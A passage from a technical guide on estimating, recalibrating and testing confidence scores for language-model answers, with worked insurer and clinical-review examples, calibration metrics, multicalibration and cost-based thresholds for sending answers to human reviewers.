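A class also has to be recognisable before anyone knows whether the answer is right. "Questions with an out-of-date document" is a useful class only if the software can check the document's date. If the software misfiles an unusual question as routine, the answer gets a prior of 0.95 instead of 0.45.

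The base rate can also be estimated without naming classes. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, find the 20 labelled questions closest in meaning to the new one and use the model's record on those. If 14 of the 20 answers were correct, the local base rate is 0.70. They feed the results on these questions, the questions' similarity to the new one, and the other signals into a simple classifier.

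The benefit was small in tests of three versions of GPT-4.1 on four sets of questions. Adding the neighbours to the model's own confidence raised the ROC-AUC by about 0.015 on average, with changes ranging from −0.001 to +0.035. Each set was fairly uniform, for example only science questions or only short factual ones, so its neighbourhoods may have differed little. An insurer whose accuracy ranges from 45% to 95% would probably gain more, but it would also need many labelled questions, since the smallest set in these tests had 4,326.

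### When a class has few labels

Rare classes tend to have the fewest labels and the most errors. If the insurer labels 200 answers at random, only about 20 will be answers to unusual questions. If 9 of those 20 are correct, the true accuracy on unusual questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%. When the samples agree on an unusual question, the posterior could then be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.81. The insurer can narrow these ranges with the same amount of work by labelling 100 answers to routine questions and 100 to unusual ones, which gives five times as many labels for the unusual questions.

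Oni and colleagues' method, *evidence-calibrated selection*, starts with no labels and learns from each round of clinicians' reviews, so they had to work with small counts throughout. The method uses two steps to estimate the chance that a decision by the model is wrong.

The method first looks at all reviewed changes of treatment with the same pattern, such as "drug added". If clinicians have reviewed n of them and decided that a advanced to a new line, the estimated rate of advancing is:

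r = (a + 1) / (n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when n is small. The prior probability of an error, π, is r if the model's answer is "no advance" and 1 − r if it is "advance".

The method then looks only at reviewed cases with the same pattern where the model made the same decision. If there are m of these and clinicians overturned e, then:

probability of error = (e + 4π) / (m + 4)

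This is a *Beta-binomial* estimate, named after the two probability distributions it uses. The prior counts as much as four reviewed cases. With no reviewed cases the formula returns π, and with hundreds it returns almost exactly the observed share e/m.

Suppose clinicians have reviewed 8 similar changes and decided that 7 advanced to a new line, so r = 8/10 = 0.8. For a new patient, the model says "no advance", so π = 0.8. The model said "no advance" for 2 of the 8 reviewed cases, and clinicians overturned 1 of those. The probability of an error is (1 + 4 × 0.8)/(2 + 4) = 4.2/6 = 0.70, so the confidence score is 0.30.

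If the model's decision is instead "advance", π = 0.2. Clinicians upheld all 6 earlier decisions of that type, so the probability of an error is (0 + 0.8)/(6 + 4) = 0.08 and the score is 0.92. The method can give very different scores to two decisions about the same pattern without needing a confidence estimate from the model.

The prior in this method gives rather low scores to decisions that go against the usual pattern. Setting π = 0.8 amounts to assuming that the model's "no advance" contains no information about the patient. If the model is good at spotting exceptions, the score will be too low until enough reviews show that it is. With 20 such decisions and 10 overturned, the probability of an error would be (10 + 3.2)/24 = 0.55, or slightly less, because the reviews would also lower r.

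### How much review the better prior saved

Oni and colleagues tested the method by simulating clinicians' review of 100 random groups of 100 patients. They scored each patient by multiplying together the scores for all of that patient's treatment changes. In each round, the simulated clinicians corrected any errors for the seven patients with the lowest scores, using decisions that real clinicians had already made. The researchers counted how many patients the clinicians had to review before at most 5% of the group still had an uncorrected error.

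| How patients were chosen for review | Share reviewed to reach 5% |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest self-reported confidence first | 62.2% |
| Evidence-calibrated selection | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

Self-reported confidence did worse because it barely varied. The model rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 96% of its decisions, so a patient's score depended mostly on how many decisions the record contained. Among unreviewed patients with a score below 0.5, 62% had an error under evidence-calibrated selection and 24% under self-reported confidence. The ECE was 0.058 for evidence-calibrated selection and 0.278 for self-reported confidence.

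The scores also give a running estimate of the remaining errors, which a real project needs because nobody knows the true number. This estimate was conservative. When it fell to 5%, after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients, only 2.1% of the group still had an error. Someone who stopped at that point would have reviewed more patients than necessary, but fewer than with self-reported confidence.

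The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it learned from the clinicians' labels while the self-reported scores were used without recalibration. A fairer comparison would have recalibrated those scores on the same labels or combined them with the type of case. The study also used one fairly small model and one disease, and all four researchers work at Bristol Myers Squibb, the drug company that developed the method. Still, the result fits the distribution of the errors, since any method that sends transplants and repeated combinations to clinicians early will find many of the errors.

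### Choosing the weight, or keeping a range

The weight of 4 in the formula was a choice, and in a small class it can decide the result. Suppose the insurer starts selling travel cover, and handlers have checked five answers about it, all correct. The insurer doesn't know whether travel questions will resemble routine ones or unusual ones, so the starting rate could be 0.95 or 0.45. It is also unsure whether to give that rate the weight of 4 labels or 30.

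With a rate of 0.45 and a weight of 30, the estimated accuracy is (5 + 13.5)/35 = 0.53. With a rate of 0.95 and a weight of 4, it is (5 + 3.8)/9 = 0.98. Reporting either estimate without comment would hide that it comes mostly from the assumed rate and weight.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, keep the whole range. Their method, HIP-LLM, asks an assessor for intervals instead of single values. An assessor might believe that a model's accuracy on reasoning tasks is between 0.8 and 0.9, with a strength equivalent to between 30 and 100 earlier observations. The software repeats the calculation for many priors within those intervals and reports the lowest and highest results. (A simple example in the paper has a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10, with both parameters of the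 prior between 1 and 3. The posterior mean should run from 0.29 to 0.43, although the paper prints 0.31 to 0.38.)

The range also shows whether the insurer needs more labels. For travel answers with agreeing samples, an accuracy between 0.53 and 0.98 gives a posterior between 0.73 and 0.99. The insurer's confidence target of 0.875 lies inside that range, so whether the answer goes out depends on the choice of prior. If handlers check 100 answers and 90 are correct, the estimated accuracy lies between 0.80 and 0.91 and the posterior between 0.90 and 0.96. The whole posterior range is then above the target, so every prior in the range leads to the same decision.

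HIP-LLM also shares information between related classes, which statisticians call partial pooling. It assumes that the accuracies of related classes, such as two kinds of coding task, cluster around a common average. The estimate for a class with few labels stays near that average, while the estimate for a class with many labels depends mostly on its own results. The formula for each class has the same form as the one in evidence-calibrated selection, but HIP-LLM estimates the strength of the clustering from the data and the assessor's intervals instead of fixing it at 4.

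The method's main advantage seems to be openness about assumptions, because it was not clearly more accurate. In a simulation with a true accuracy of 0.586 and 100 to 1,000 samples per class, HIP-LLM's central estimates ran from 0.574 to 0.582 and so missed the true value. A plain Beta-binomial estimate without partial pooling gave 0.578. The widest 90% interval, from 0.545 to 0.610, did contain the true value. A range of central estimates covers only doubt about the prior, so the insurer also needs the wider interval, which allows for chance in the sample. (In the simulation with more samples, two of the three HIP-LLM results list central estimates outside their own 90% intervals, which can't be right.)

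When there are no labels, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* suggests a rough test. The user turns off web search and asks the model an easy question on the topic with a known answer. If the model gets it wrong, the user shouldn't trust it on that topic. The evidence is thin, with 640 questions on eight topics, and the post's author states that they are not an AI researcher. The insurer also learns little from a pass about how the model handles unusual questions, because a model can correctly define a waiting period and still misinterpret the one in this policy.

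### Borrowing a base rate from a benchmark

A published accuracy figure is not a reliable substitute for labels, because it was measured on someone else's questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the mix of tasks that users bring to a system its *operational profile*, a term from software engineering. They measured GPT-4o's accuracy at 91% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 55% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from high-school exams.

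GPT-4o's accuracy on "reading questions" is therefore 87% for users who bring 10% RACE-H questions and 59% for users who bring 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change in the mix moves the average only from 89% to 85%. (The smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82% on RACE-H, so something other than ability, such as the answer format, may explain part of GPT-4o's low score.)

An insurer can estimate its own mix of questions by sorting those in its logs into classes and counting them. Weighting borrowed accuracy rates by this mix corrects the average for the mix, but not the rates within each class. Another insurer's "routine" questions may be shorter, or its policies clearer, so a class with 95% accuracy there could have 88% at this insurer. A borrowed rate works best as a starting value with a low weight, so that the insurer's own labels soon replace it. The insurer's own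 rates can also change, so it has to keep checking them after launch.

### Counting the same evidence twice

With Bayes' rule, a second signal can be added by multiplying the odds by another likelihood ratio. This is valid only if the two signals are independent among correct answers and also among wrong ones, which is rarely true of signals from the same model.

Suppose the insurer adds token probabilities to the agreement check and finds that they are also high for 94% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the two signals were independent in this sense, an unusual answer that passed both checks would have odds of 0.82 × 2.35 × 2.35 = 4.5 and a score of 0.82. But if the token probabilities are high exactly when the samples agree, the second check adds nothing, and the right score is still 0.66. Real signals usually fall between these two cases.

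The prior can overlap with the evidence in the same way. In the worked case from the myeloma study, the 2 "no advance" decisions are among the 8 reviewed changes that set the prior, so the method uses their labels twice. Leaving them out of the prior gives r = 7/8 = 0.875 and a probability of error of (1 + 3.5)/6 = 0.75 instead of 0.70. The difference is small here, but a careful developer would use separate labels for the two steps.

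Another mistake is to multiply the scores themselves. Multiplying a prior of 0.95 by a favourable score of 0.90 from another signal gives 0.855, so two good signs make the answer look worse than either one alone. Multiplying scores makes sense only when several separate things all have to be right, as with the decisions in one patient's record.

With two yes/no signals, the simplest remedy is to treat each combination as one piece of evidence. The insurer finds the share of correct answers that pass both checks and the share of wrong answers that do, then divides the first by the second. But the number of combinations doubles with each new signal, so there are soon too few labelled answers to estimate a ratio for each combination.

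A classifier such as logistic regression needs fewer labels because it learns one weight per signal. If two signals carry mostly the same information, they share the weight that one of them would have had alone. Mbacke and colleagues combine signals this way and include the record on neighbouring questions. When combined with scores from 20 extra samples, their classifier had a higher ROC-AUC than either the model's stated confidence or the best sampling score in 11 of 12 comparisons, and fell slightly short in the other. The insurer could use the kind of question, the agreement among samples and the token probabilities as inputs to such a classifier. It would still need enough labelled unusual answers, because a classifier trained almost entirely on routine ones can learn little about when the unusual ones are wrong.

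## Recalibrating the score and testing it

Bayes' rule and a classifier both give a score between 0 and 1, but the likelihood ratios used in Bayes' rule may be slightly wrong, and a classifier can be overconfident. Recalibration adjusts these scores using one set of labelled answers, and a second set shows whether the adjustment worked.

### Labelling and splitting the answers

1. The developer draws answers from real use, and experts label each one correct or incorrect without seeing its score.
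2. The developer splits the labelled answers at random into two parts.
3. On the first part, the developer fits a mapping from raw scores to the observed frequency of correct answers.
4. The developer applies the mapping to the second part and compares the new scores with the labels.

The sample has to cover the whole range of scores. If the insurer labels only the answers that handlers already reviewed because they looked doubtful, it learns nothing about the high-scoring answers, which go to customers without review.

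Labelling extra answers to unusual questions gives better estimates for them, but it also overrepresents them in the sample. In a sample with 500 routine and 500 unusual questions, 70% of answers are correct, compared with 90% in real use, where routine questions outnumber unusual ones 900 to 100. A mapping fitted to that sample would give scores that are too low overall. Counting each routine answer 1.8 times and each unusual one 0.2 times restores the real proportions.

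Near-duplicate questions belong on the same side of the split. If fifty customers ask about the same storm, a mapping fitted on half of their questions will look more accurate on the other half than it would on unrelated questions. Alves and Vermeersch used a split of SQuAD in which no article has questions on both sides, and merged repeated questions.

A developer with few labels can use cross-fitting instead of a single split. The developer divides the answers into ten parts, fits the mapping on nine, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Every answer then gets a score from a mapping fitted without its label.

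### Choosing a mapping

*Temperature scaling* fits one number, T. It converts a score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), divides them by T and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. A score of 0.50 doesn't change, and no score can cross 0.50. The method can therefore correct scores that are too far from 0.50 or too close to it, but it can't lower a score of 0.90 to 0.30 when only 30% of those answers are right.

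*Platt scaling* adds a second number that shifts every score up or down:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b

With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and one of 0.50 becomes 0.38. If the scores are already calibrated, the fit should return a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves them unchanged. Platt scaling assumes one smooth curve describes the error over the whole range.

*Histogram binning* makes no assumption about the shape of the calibration curve. It sorts the answers into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of answers in that bin that are correct. But each bin needs its own labels. A bin of 100 answers with 90% correct has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 900 labels in that bin.

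*Isotonic regression* chooses the bins from the data and assumes only that a higher score never means lower accuracy. Suppose five equal groups of answers, from the lowest scores to the highest, are 40%, 60%, 55%, 80% and 95% correct. The third group has higher scores than the second but lower accuracy, so isotonic regression merges the two and gives both a confidence of 57.5%.

| Mapping | What it fits | What it assumes | Labels needed (rough guide) |
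|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | Scores are too extreme or too timid, but right at 0.50 | A few hundred |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | One smooth curve corrects every score | A few hundred |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase | Higher scores never mean lower accuracy | Several hundred to a few thousand |
| Histogram binning | One number per bin | Answers within a bin are about equally reliable | About 100 per bin |

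The number of wrong answers matters as much as the total. A random sample of 200 of the insurer's answers contains about 20 errors, a small number for learning where errors become common. Abbasli and colleagues note that the two flexible methods need a lot of data and can make a score worse when there are few labels. They also describe a hybrid that fits a smooth curve on one part of the labels, sets the bin boundaries on a second and computes the bin averages on a third.

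Some tests need far fewer labels. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of GPT-oss-120B on SimpleQA. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 with either 1,000 or 50 labels, but 0.14 with 25 and 0.24 with 10. This was probably an easy case. The model got only 12% of the questions right although its stated confidence was high, so the regression mainly had to estimate one number, the average accuracy. The insurer needs more labels because it needs to know how accuracy changes as the score rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

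Flexible mappings are also weakest at the top of the range, where the insurer relies on them most. If the 20 highest-scoring labelled answers are all correct, isotonic regression and histogram binning can both return a score of 1.00. But if the true accuracy were 90%, all 20 would still be correct about one time in eight. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one, as in the formula from the myeloma study, gives a safer score of 21/22, or about 0.95.

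Platt scaling never changes the order of the answers when a is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, and histogram binning can reverse the order of neighbouring bins by chance. I would start with Platt scaling and move to isotonic regression only if the held-out test answers show a pattern that the smooth Platt curve misses.

### Measuring calibration and information

As a formula, the ECE over bins of answers with similar scores is:

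ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − mean scoreₖ|

Here nₖ of the N test answers fall in bin k. The Brier score splits into three parts over the same bins:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (mean scoreₖ − accuracyₖ)². This is the calibration error, so lower is better.
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (accuracyₖ − overall accuracy)². It measures how far the bins differ from the average, so higher is better.
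- Uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy). It depends on the answers and not on the score.

(The split is exact if all answers in a bin have the same score, and otherwise slightly off.)

If all the insurer's answers get a score of 0.90, they fall in one bin, where the mean score and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. Resolution is also 0, because a single bin's accuracy can't differ from the overall accuracy, and the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The table compares this constant score with the prior for each kind of question and with the posteriors from the previous section, which also use agreement among samples.

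| Score for the insurer's answers | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for routine, 0.45 for unusual | 0 | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| Kind of question and agreement among samples | 0 | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.87 |

All three scores are perfectly calibrated over the insurer's answers and differ only in the other columns. The first row also gives a quick check for any published Brier score. At 90% accuracy, a confidence score with a Brier score above 0.09 does worse than assigning 90% confidence to every answer.

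ECE also depends on the choice of bins and the sample size, a known problem that *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) lists. Chance alone pushes ECE above zero. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score sorts 1,000 answers into ten bins of 100, each with a true accuracy of about 90%. The observed accuracy in each bin will differ from the true accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points on average, so the ECE will be about 0.024. With 250 answers, it would be about 0.05. A test on 1,000 answers therefore can't distinguish a score with an ECE of 0.02 from a perfectly calibrated one, and a difference between 0.02 and 0.03 means little.

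Putting the same number of answers in each bin avoids nearly empty bins. A developer should also plot each bin's accuracy against its mean score to see whether the calibration errors are among high scores, where answers go unreviewed, or among low scores, where they do less harm.

### Eight scores on the same answers

Alves and Vermeersch ran the most useful comparison for an operator, because they also measured *coverage at a target accuracy*. This is the share of all answers that pass the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers reach a target, such as 95% correct.

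Their model was gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It answered 10,705 test questions and got 81% right. They compared eight scores:

- A probe, which they call a confidence score head, reads the network's internal state at the last token. It has only 2,305 parameters.
- Three text-only classifiers (logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees) read numerical summaries of the passage, question and answer.
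- The average token probability covers only the tokens of the short answer.
- Laya, a small separate model, returns a probability for a yes/no question without writing any text.
- The same 2-billion-parameter model judges the answer in a second call.
- In the self-score, the model states its confidence along with its answer.

| Score | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | ROC-AUC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
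|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Random forest on text | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| XGBoost on text | 0.27 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 17.8% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Logistic regression on text | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 9.0% |
| Model as judge | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Self-score | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

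The three scores with the lowest ECE allow almost no answers to be accepted automatically. The self-score took only eight distinct values across more than 10,000 answers, and no threshold on it selected a group of answers that was at least 90% correct. Platt scaling makes all eight scores about equally well calibrated but leaves their ROC-AUC and coverage unchanged.

The probe's initial ECE was poor because its scores were too low. Training gave correct answers less weight because they outnumbered incorrect ones, and the automatic grading was stricter on the training questions, which had one reference answer each, than on the test questions, which often had several. Rescaling lowered the probe's Brier score from 0.16, no better than giving every answer the same score, to 0.09, the best of the eight.

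ROC-AUC alone isn't enough to compare scores either. Four scores have a ROC-AUC of 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranges from 9.0% to 22.7%. Coverage at a high accuracy target depends only on the very top of the ranking, where a few wrong answers force the threshold up. The probe also made review more productive. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers it sent to reviewers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

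Alves and Vermeersch had chosen these thresholds on the same answers they used to measure coverage, so they repeated the analysis with ten-fold cross-fitting. The probe's coverage fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 61.9%. But the logistic regression on text, with a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on new answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

The probe's performance fell much more on unfamiliar material. On 8,724 questions from six other reading datasets, which include biomedical abstracts, film plots and school textbooks, the model's accuracy was 65%. The probe still ranked answers well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.83. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accepted answers were 88% correct instead of 95%, and coverage at the 95% target fell to 20.7%. That coverage figure is optimistic because it uses a threshold chosen on the new answers themselves. The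 other seven scores reached at most 0.4% coverage. Part of the fall comes from the model's lower accuracy and part from a shift in the scores, but the data don't show how much each contributed.

The study covers one small, compressed model, and all but 164 of the test answers come from SQuAD. The other 164 come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On these, the probe had a ROC-AUC of about 0.6, which is too uncertain to rank it against the other methods. A larger judge might have done far better. Automatic grading supplied the 88,086 labelled answers that the probe learned from, and an insurer would not have that many. The researchers' employer, the consulting company Egen AI, funded the work, and the code is not public. These limitations affect the 62.1% figure but not the gap between calibration and usefulness.

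### Calibration within groups

A score that is calibrated overall can still be wrong for particular kinds of question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers questions about state capitals and supplies academic citations for theorems. Its score could be too low for every capital and too high for every citation and still be perfectly calibrated overall. Using a single prior for all the insurer's questions causes the same problem.

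The simplest requirement is that the average score in each group equals the group's accuracy. This is too weak by itself. Suppose the insurer gives half of the unusual answers 0.80 and the other half 0.10, and 45% of each half are correct. The average score is 0.45, as it should be, but both numbers are wrong. Group calibration requires the scores to be right at every value within the group. *Multicalibration* requires this for a whole list of groups at once, including overlapping ones:

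P(correct | score = p and the answer belongs to group g) = p, for every score p and every group g on the list

A question about a burst pipe in a rented house belongs to both "water damage" and "tenants", so correcting the scores for one group can disturb the other. The standard algorithm therefore makes one correction at a time:

1. Round the scores to a grid, such as 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0.
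2. For every combination of a score and a group, multiply the combination's share of all answers by the square of the gap between its score and its accuracy.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and move its score to its observed accuracy.
4. Repeat until every remaining result is below a chosen tolerance.

If every answer starts with a score of 0.90, the insurer's results in step 2 are 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.020 for unusual questions and 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.002 for routine ones. The first correction moves the scores for unusual questions to 0.45, and the second moves those for routine questions to 0.95, provided the grid is fine enough to include both values. Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the amount calculated in step 2, so together they reduce it from 0.090 to 0.068, as in the table above.

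Detommaso and colleagues tested this on six sets of questions with four language models, all now old and the largest with 13 billion parameters. The basic algorithm overfitted because some combinations contained very few labelled answers. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, its Brier score was 0.252, compared with 0.230 for histogram binning without groups. An improved version, which corrects larger sets of answers at a time and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls, scored 0.225.

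The benefit is clearer topic by topic. For law questions, the typical gap between score and accuracy was about 36 points before recalibration, 22 points after plain histogram binning and 9 points with the improved algorithm. For medicine, the gaps were 25, 23 and 8 points. The improved algorithm had smaller gaps than plain binning on 12 of 16 topics and larger gaps on the other four, including religion and political science.

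A logistic regression that takes the score and the group labels as inputs did about as well as the improved algorithm, with a Brier score of 0.224 on MMLU. It guarantees only the weaker requirement about averages, but it is much simpler. For the insurer it amounts to Platt scaling with one extra number, a shift for unusual questions:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b + c × (1 if unusual, 0 if routine)

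The choice of groups limits what any of these methods can find. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, first calibrated a score by topic for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the score looked very well calibrated. They then split these answers by whether the model had weighed several plausible answers in its written reasoning. When it had, only 50.0% of the answers were correct, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The first group has only about 34 answers, and the researchers presumably picked a striking case, but a 40-point gap is far too large to be chance in a sample of that size.

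They had another model answer fixed questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and used the replies to define extra groups.

| Recalibration method | Brier score on MMLU | Brier score on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.148 |
| Groups by topic | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| Groups by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.125 |
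| Both | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Plain binning provides most of the improvement, about 80% on MMLU and 86% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The groups add a smaller gain on all four benchmarks in the study, so a developer with limited time should recalibrate before adding groups. Groups based on reasoning also require access to the reasoning text, which some services don't return.

It can also be useful to group questions by how many acceptable answers they have. Wang and Ni (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on 12,000 factual questions. As the number of valid answers rose, the models were right more often, but their estimated confidence fell. A single mapping for all these questions would probably give confidence that is too high for questions with one right answer and too low for the rest.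 The insurer could treat "name one document that proves ownership" as a separate group.

Developers can only check the groups they think of. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) instead uses numerical representations of the questions to search for regions where a model is over- or underconfident. Developers need to check any region found this way on fresh labels, since a search through many regions will turn up some that look bad by chance.

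### Why no method can guarantee a single answer's score

Calibrating on smaller and smaller groups does not lead to a correct probability for every single answer, and Detommaso and colleagues give two reasons why. The first is that once the question and the answer are fixed, the answer is either right or wrong, so its "true probability" may be just 1 or 0.

The second reason is that the number of possible questions is practically unlimited, so the labelled data can't cover them all. The question about the burst pipe in the empty, half-let house has probably never come up before in those words. The answer to it could be right or wrong without changing any label the insurer already has, so a method that uses only those labels must give it the same score in either case. Labelling more of the other answers doesn't change this.

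To judge the new answer, the insurer has to assume that it resembles some of the labelled ones. It can do this by treating the answer as a typical member of the group "unusual questions about water damage", or by fitting a smooth curve like Platt's. The promise is then about the group, namely that about a given fraction of its answers with this score are correct. The next section covers a related promise about the error rate among all accepted answers.

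The cost of labels also limits the number of groups. Ten groups with five score bands each make 50 combinations. At 100 labels per combination and 5 euros per label, the insurer would need 5,000 labels, costing 25,000 euros. It would do better to start with the few groups where errors are common or expensive.

### A test based on decisions

Calibration and ranking matter to the insurer only because they lead to better decisions about which answers to send out. Wu and colleagues' *Behavioral Alignment Score* (BAS) measures those decisions directly. It uses the grading with a confidence target t that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The system answers whenever its score s is at least t. BAS then averages the points over all targets t from 0 to 1, which gives a short formula for each answer:

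- right answer: s
- wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

Under BAS, a right answer earns at most 1 point, while a wrong one loses 0.19 points at a confidence score s of 0.50, 1.40 at 0.90 and 3.62 at 0.99. For an answer with true probability p of being right, the expected result is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope with respect to s, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero only when s = p. BAS is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

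In an example from the paper, the first two of four answers are right. System A scores the answers 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.30, and system B scores them 0.90, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.01. If each answer has its own bin, both systems have an ECE of 0.30. With ten equal bins, B's ECE is either 0.30 or 0.20, depending on whether 0.90 falls in the top bin. The BAS is 0.32 for A and −0.45 for B, and B's is lower entirely because it gave a wrong answer a score of 0.99.

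Real models differ in the same way. Wu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-3. Newer models have since replaced them. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69), but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama stated close to 100% confidence in more of its wrong answers. All 12 models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so a system that followed their stated confidence would have done worse than one that never answered. On medical exam questions, all 12 scored above zero.

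Isotonic regression raised Llama 3.3's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.02, but giving every answer a confidence score equal to the model's accuracy of 19% would also have earned 0.19 + 0.81 × ln 0.81 = 0.02. The other four models that Wu and colleagues recalibrated also ended up with a BAS close to that of a constant score. The recalibrated scores were no longer harmful, but they contained almost no information about which answers were right.

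BAS gives every target equal weight, so it suits comparing models whose future use is unknown. The paper also defines a weighted version that concentrates on high targets. The insurer has only one target, 0.875, and would learn more from adding up the cost in euros at that threshold. BAS can also depend on a handful of answers. Wu and colleagues cap scores at 0.9999, but one wrong answer at the cap still cancels more than eight correct answers with the same score.

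### Judging someone else's score

An insurer that buys a confidence score instead of building one can ask the vendor for the following:

- The rule for "correct", and who applied it.
- The source of the test answers. Results on public trivia say little about policy questions, and results for last year's model say little about this year's.
- Proof that the test answers played no part in fitting the score, the mapping or the threshold.
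- ROC-AUC or resolution alongside ECE. A vendor who reports only an ECE of 0.02 could be selling the average accuracy.
- The overall accuracy, so that the insurer can compare the Brier score with accuracy × (1 − accuracy).
- Coverage at the insurer's own target accuracy, and the number of different values the score takes.
- Results for each important group, with the number of labelled answers in each. An accuracy of 90% from 20 answers could easily be 75%.
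- A comparison with something cheap, such as the kind of question plus token probabilities, after the same recalibration.
- Results on at least one set of questions unlike those used for fitting.

The best check is for the insurer to run the score itself on a few hundred answers that its handlers have already labelled, with extra answers to unusual questions, and calculate every figure on this list that the vendor left out.

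## Setting the threshold for sending an answer to a person

Once a score has passed these tests, the insurer can use it to decide which answers go out unread. An answer with a score of s is wrong with probability 1 − s, so sending it out costs 40 × (1 − s) euros on average. A review costs 5 euros. Sending the answer out is cheaper when

40 × (1 − s) < 5, or s > 1 − 5/40 = 0.875

In general:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

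*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the scores are perfectly calibrated and the person is always right.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a review costs 5 euros and an error costs 500, the threshold rises to 0.99. If an error costs 4 euros, the formula gives a negative number, so no answer is worth reviewing. The formula also gives the error cost implied by a chosen threshold. A manager who picks 0.95 because it sounds safe is treating an error as if it cost 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 euros.

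DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show that a constant bias in the scores shifts the threshold by the same amount. If every score is 5 points too high, a threshold of 0.875 works like one of 0.825. This does little harm near the threshold, where wrongly sending out an answer with a true probability of 0.85 costs 6 euros instead of 5, but sending out one with a true probability of 0.45 costs 22 euros. Small calibration errors are therefore tolerable, but large ones in a particular group are not.

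The rule doesn't apply to raw scores. Huang and colleagues report results for nine thresholds on their bank's probe. With a threshold of 0.1, the system withheld 14% of answers, and 94% of the rest were right. With 0.9, it withheld 52%, and 97% of the rest were right. At the insurer's costs, the daily total would be about 2,800 euros with the lower threshold and 3,200 with the higher one. About 90% of answers with raw scores between 0.1 and 0.9 were right, so reviewing them costs slightly more than it saves. An insurer that applied 0.875 to those raw scores would pay for hundreds of unnecessary reviews.

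### Reviewers who miss errors

Suppose reviewers catch only 70% of the errors they see. A review then costs 5 euros plus the expected cost of the errors that slip through, 0.3 × 40 × (1 − s). Sending the answer out is cheaper when

40 × (1 − s) < 5 + 12 × (1 − s), or s > 1 − 5/28 = 0.821

The threshold falls because each review now prevents less damage. It still costs 5 euros, but it prevents an average of only 28 euros of damage per wrong answer instead of 40, so an answer has to be more doubtful before a review is worth the money. (How many errors reviewers really catch is a matter for the section on reviewers.)

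*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a variant in which every reviewed item has the same probability r of still being wrong, whatever its score. The threshold is then 1 − r − (cost of a review / cost of an error), which is 0.845 for the insurer if r is 0.03. This variant suits reviewers who introduce their own mistakes, and the catch rate suits reviewers who overlook existing ones, though real reviewers probably do both.

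### What the two priors cost in a day

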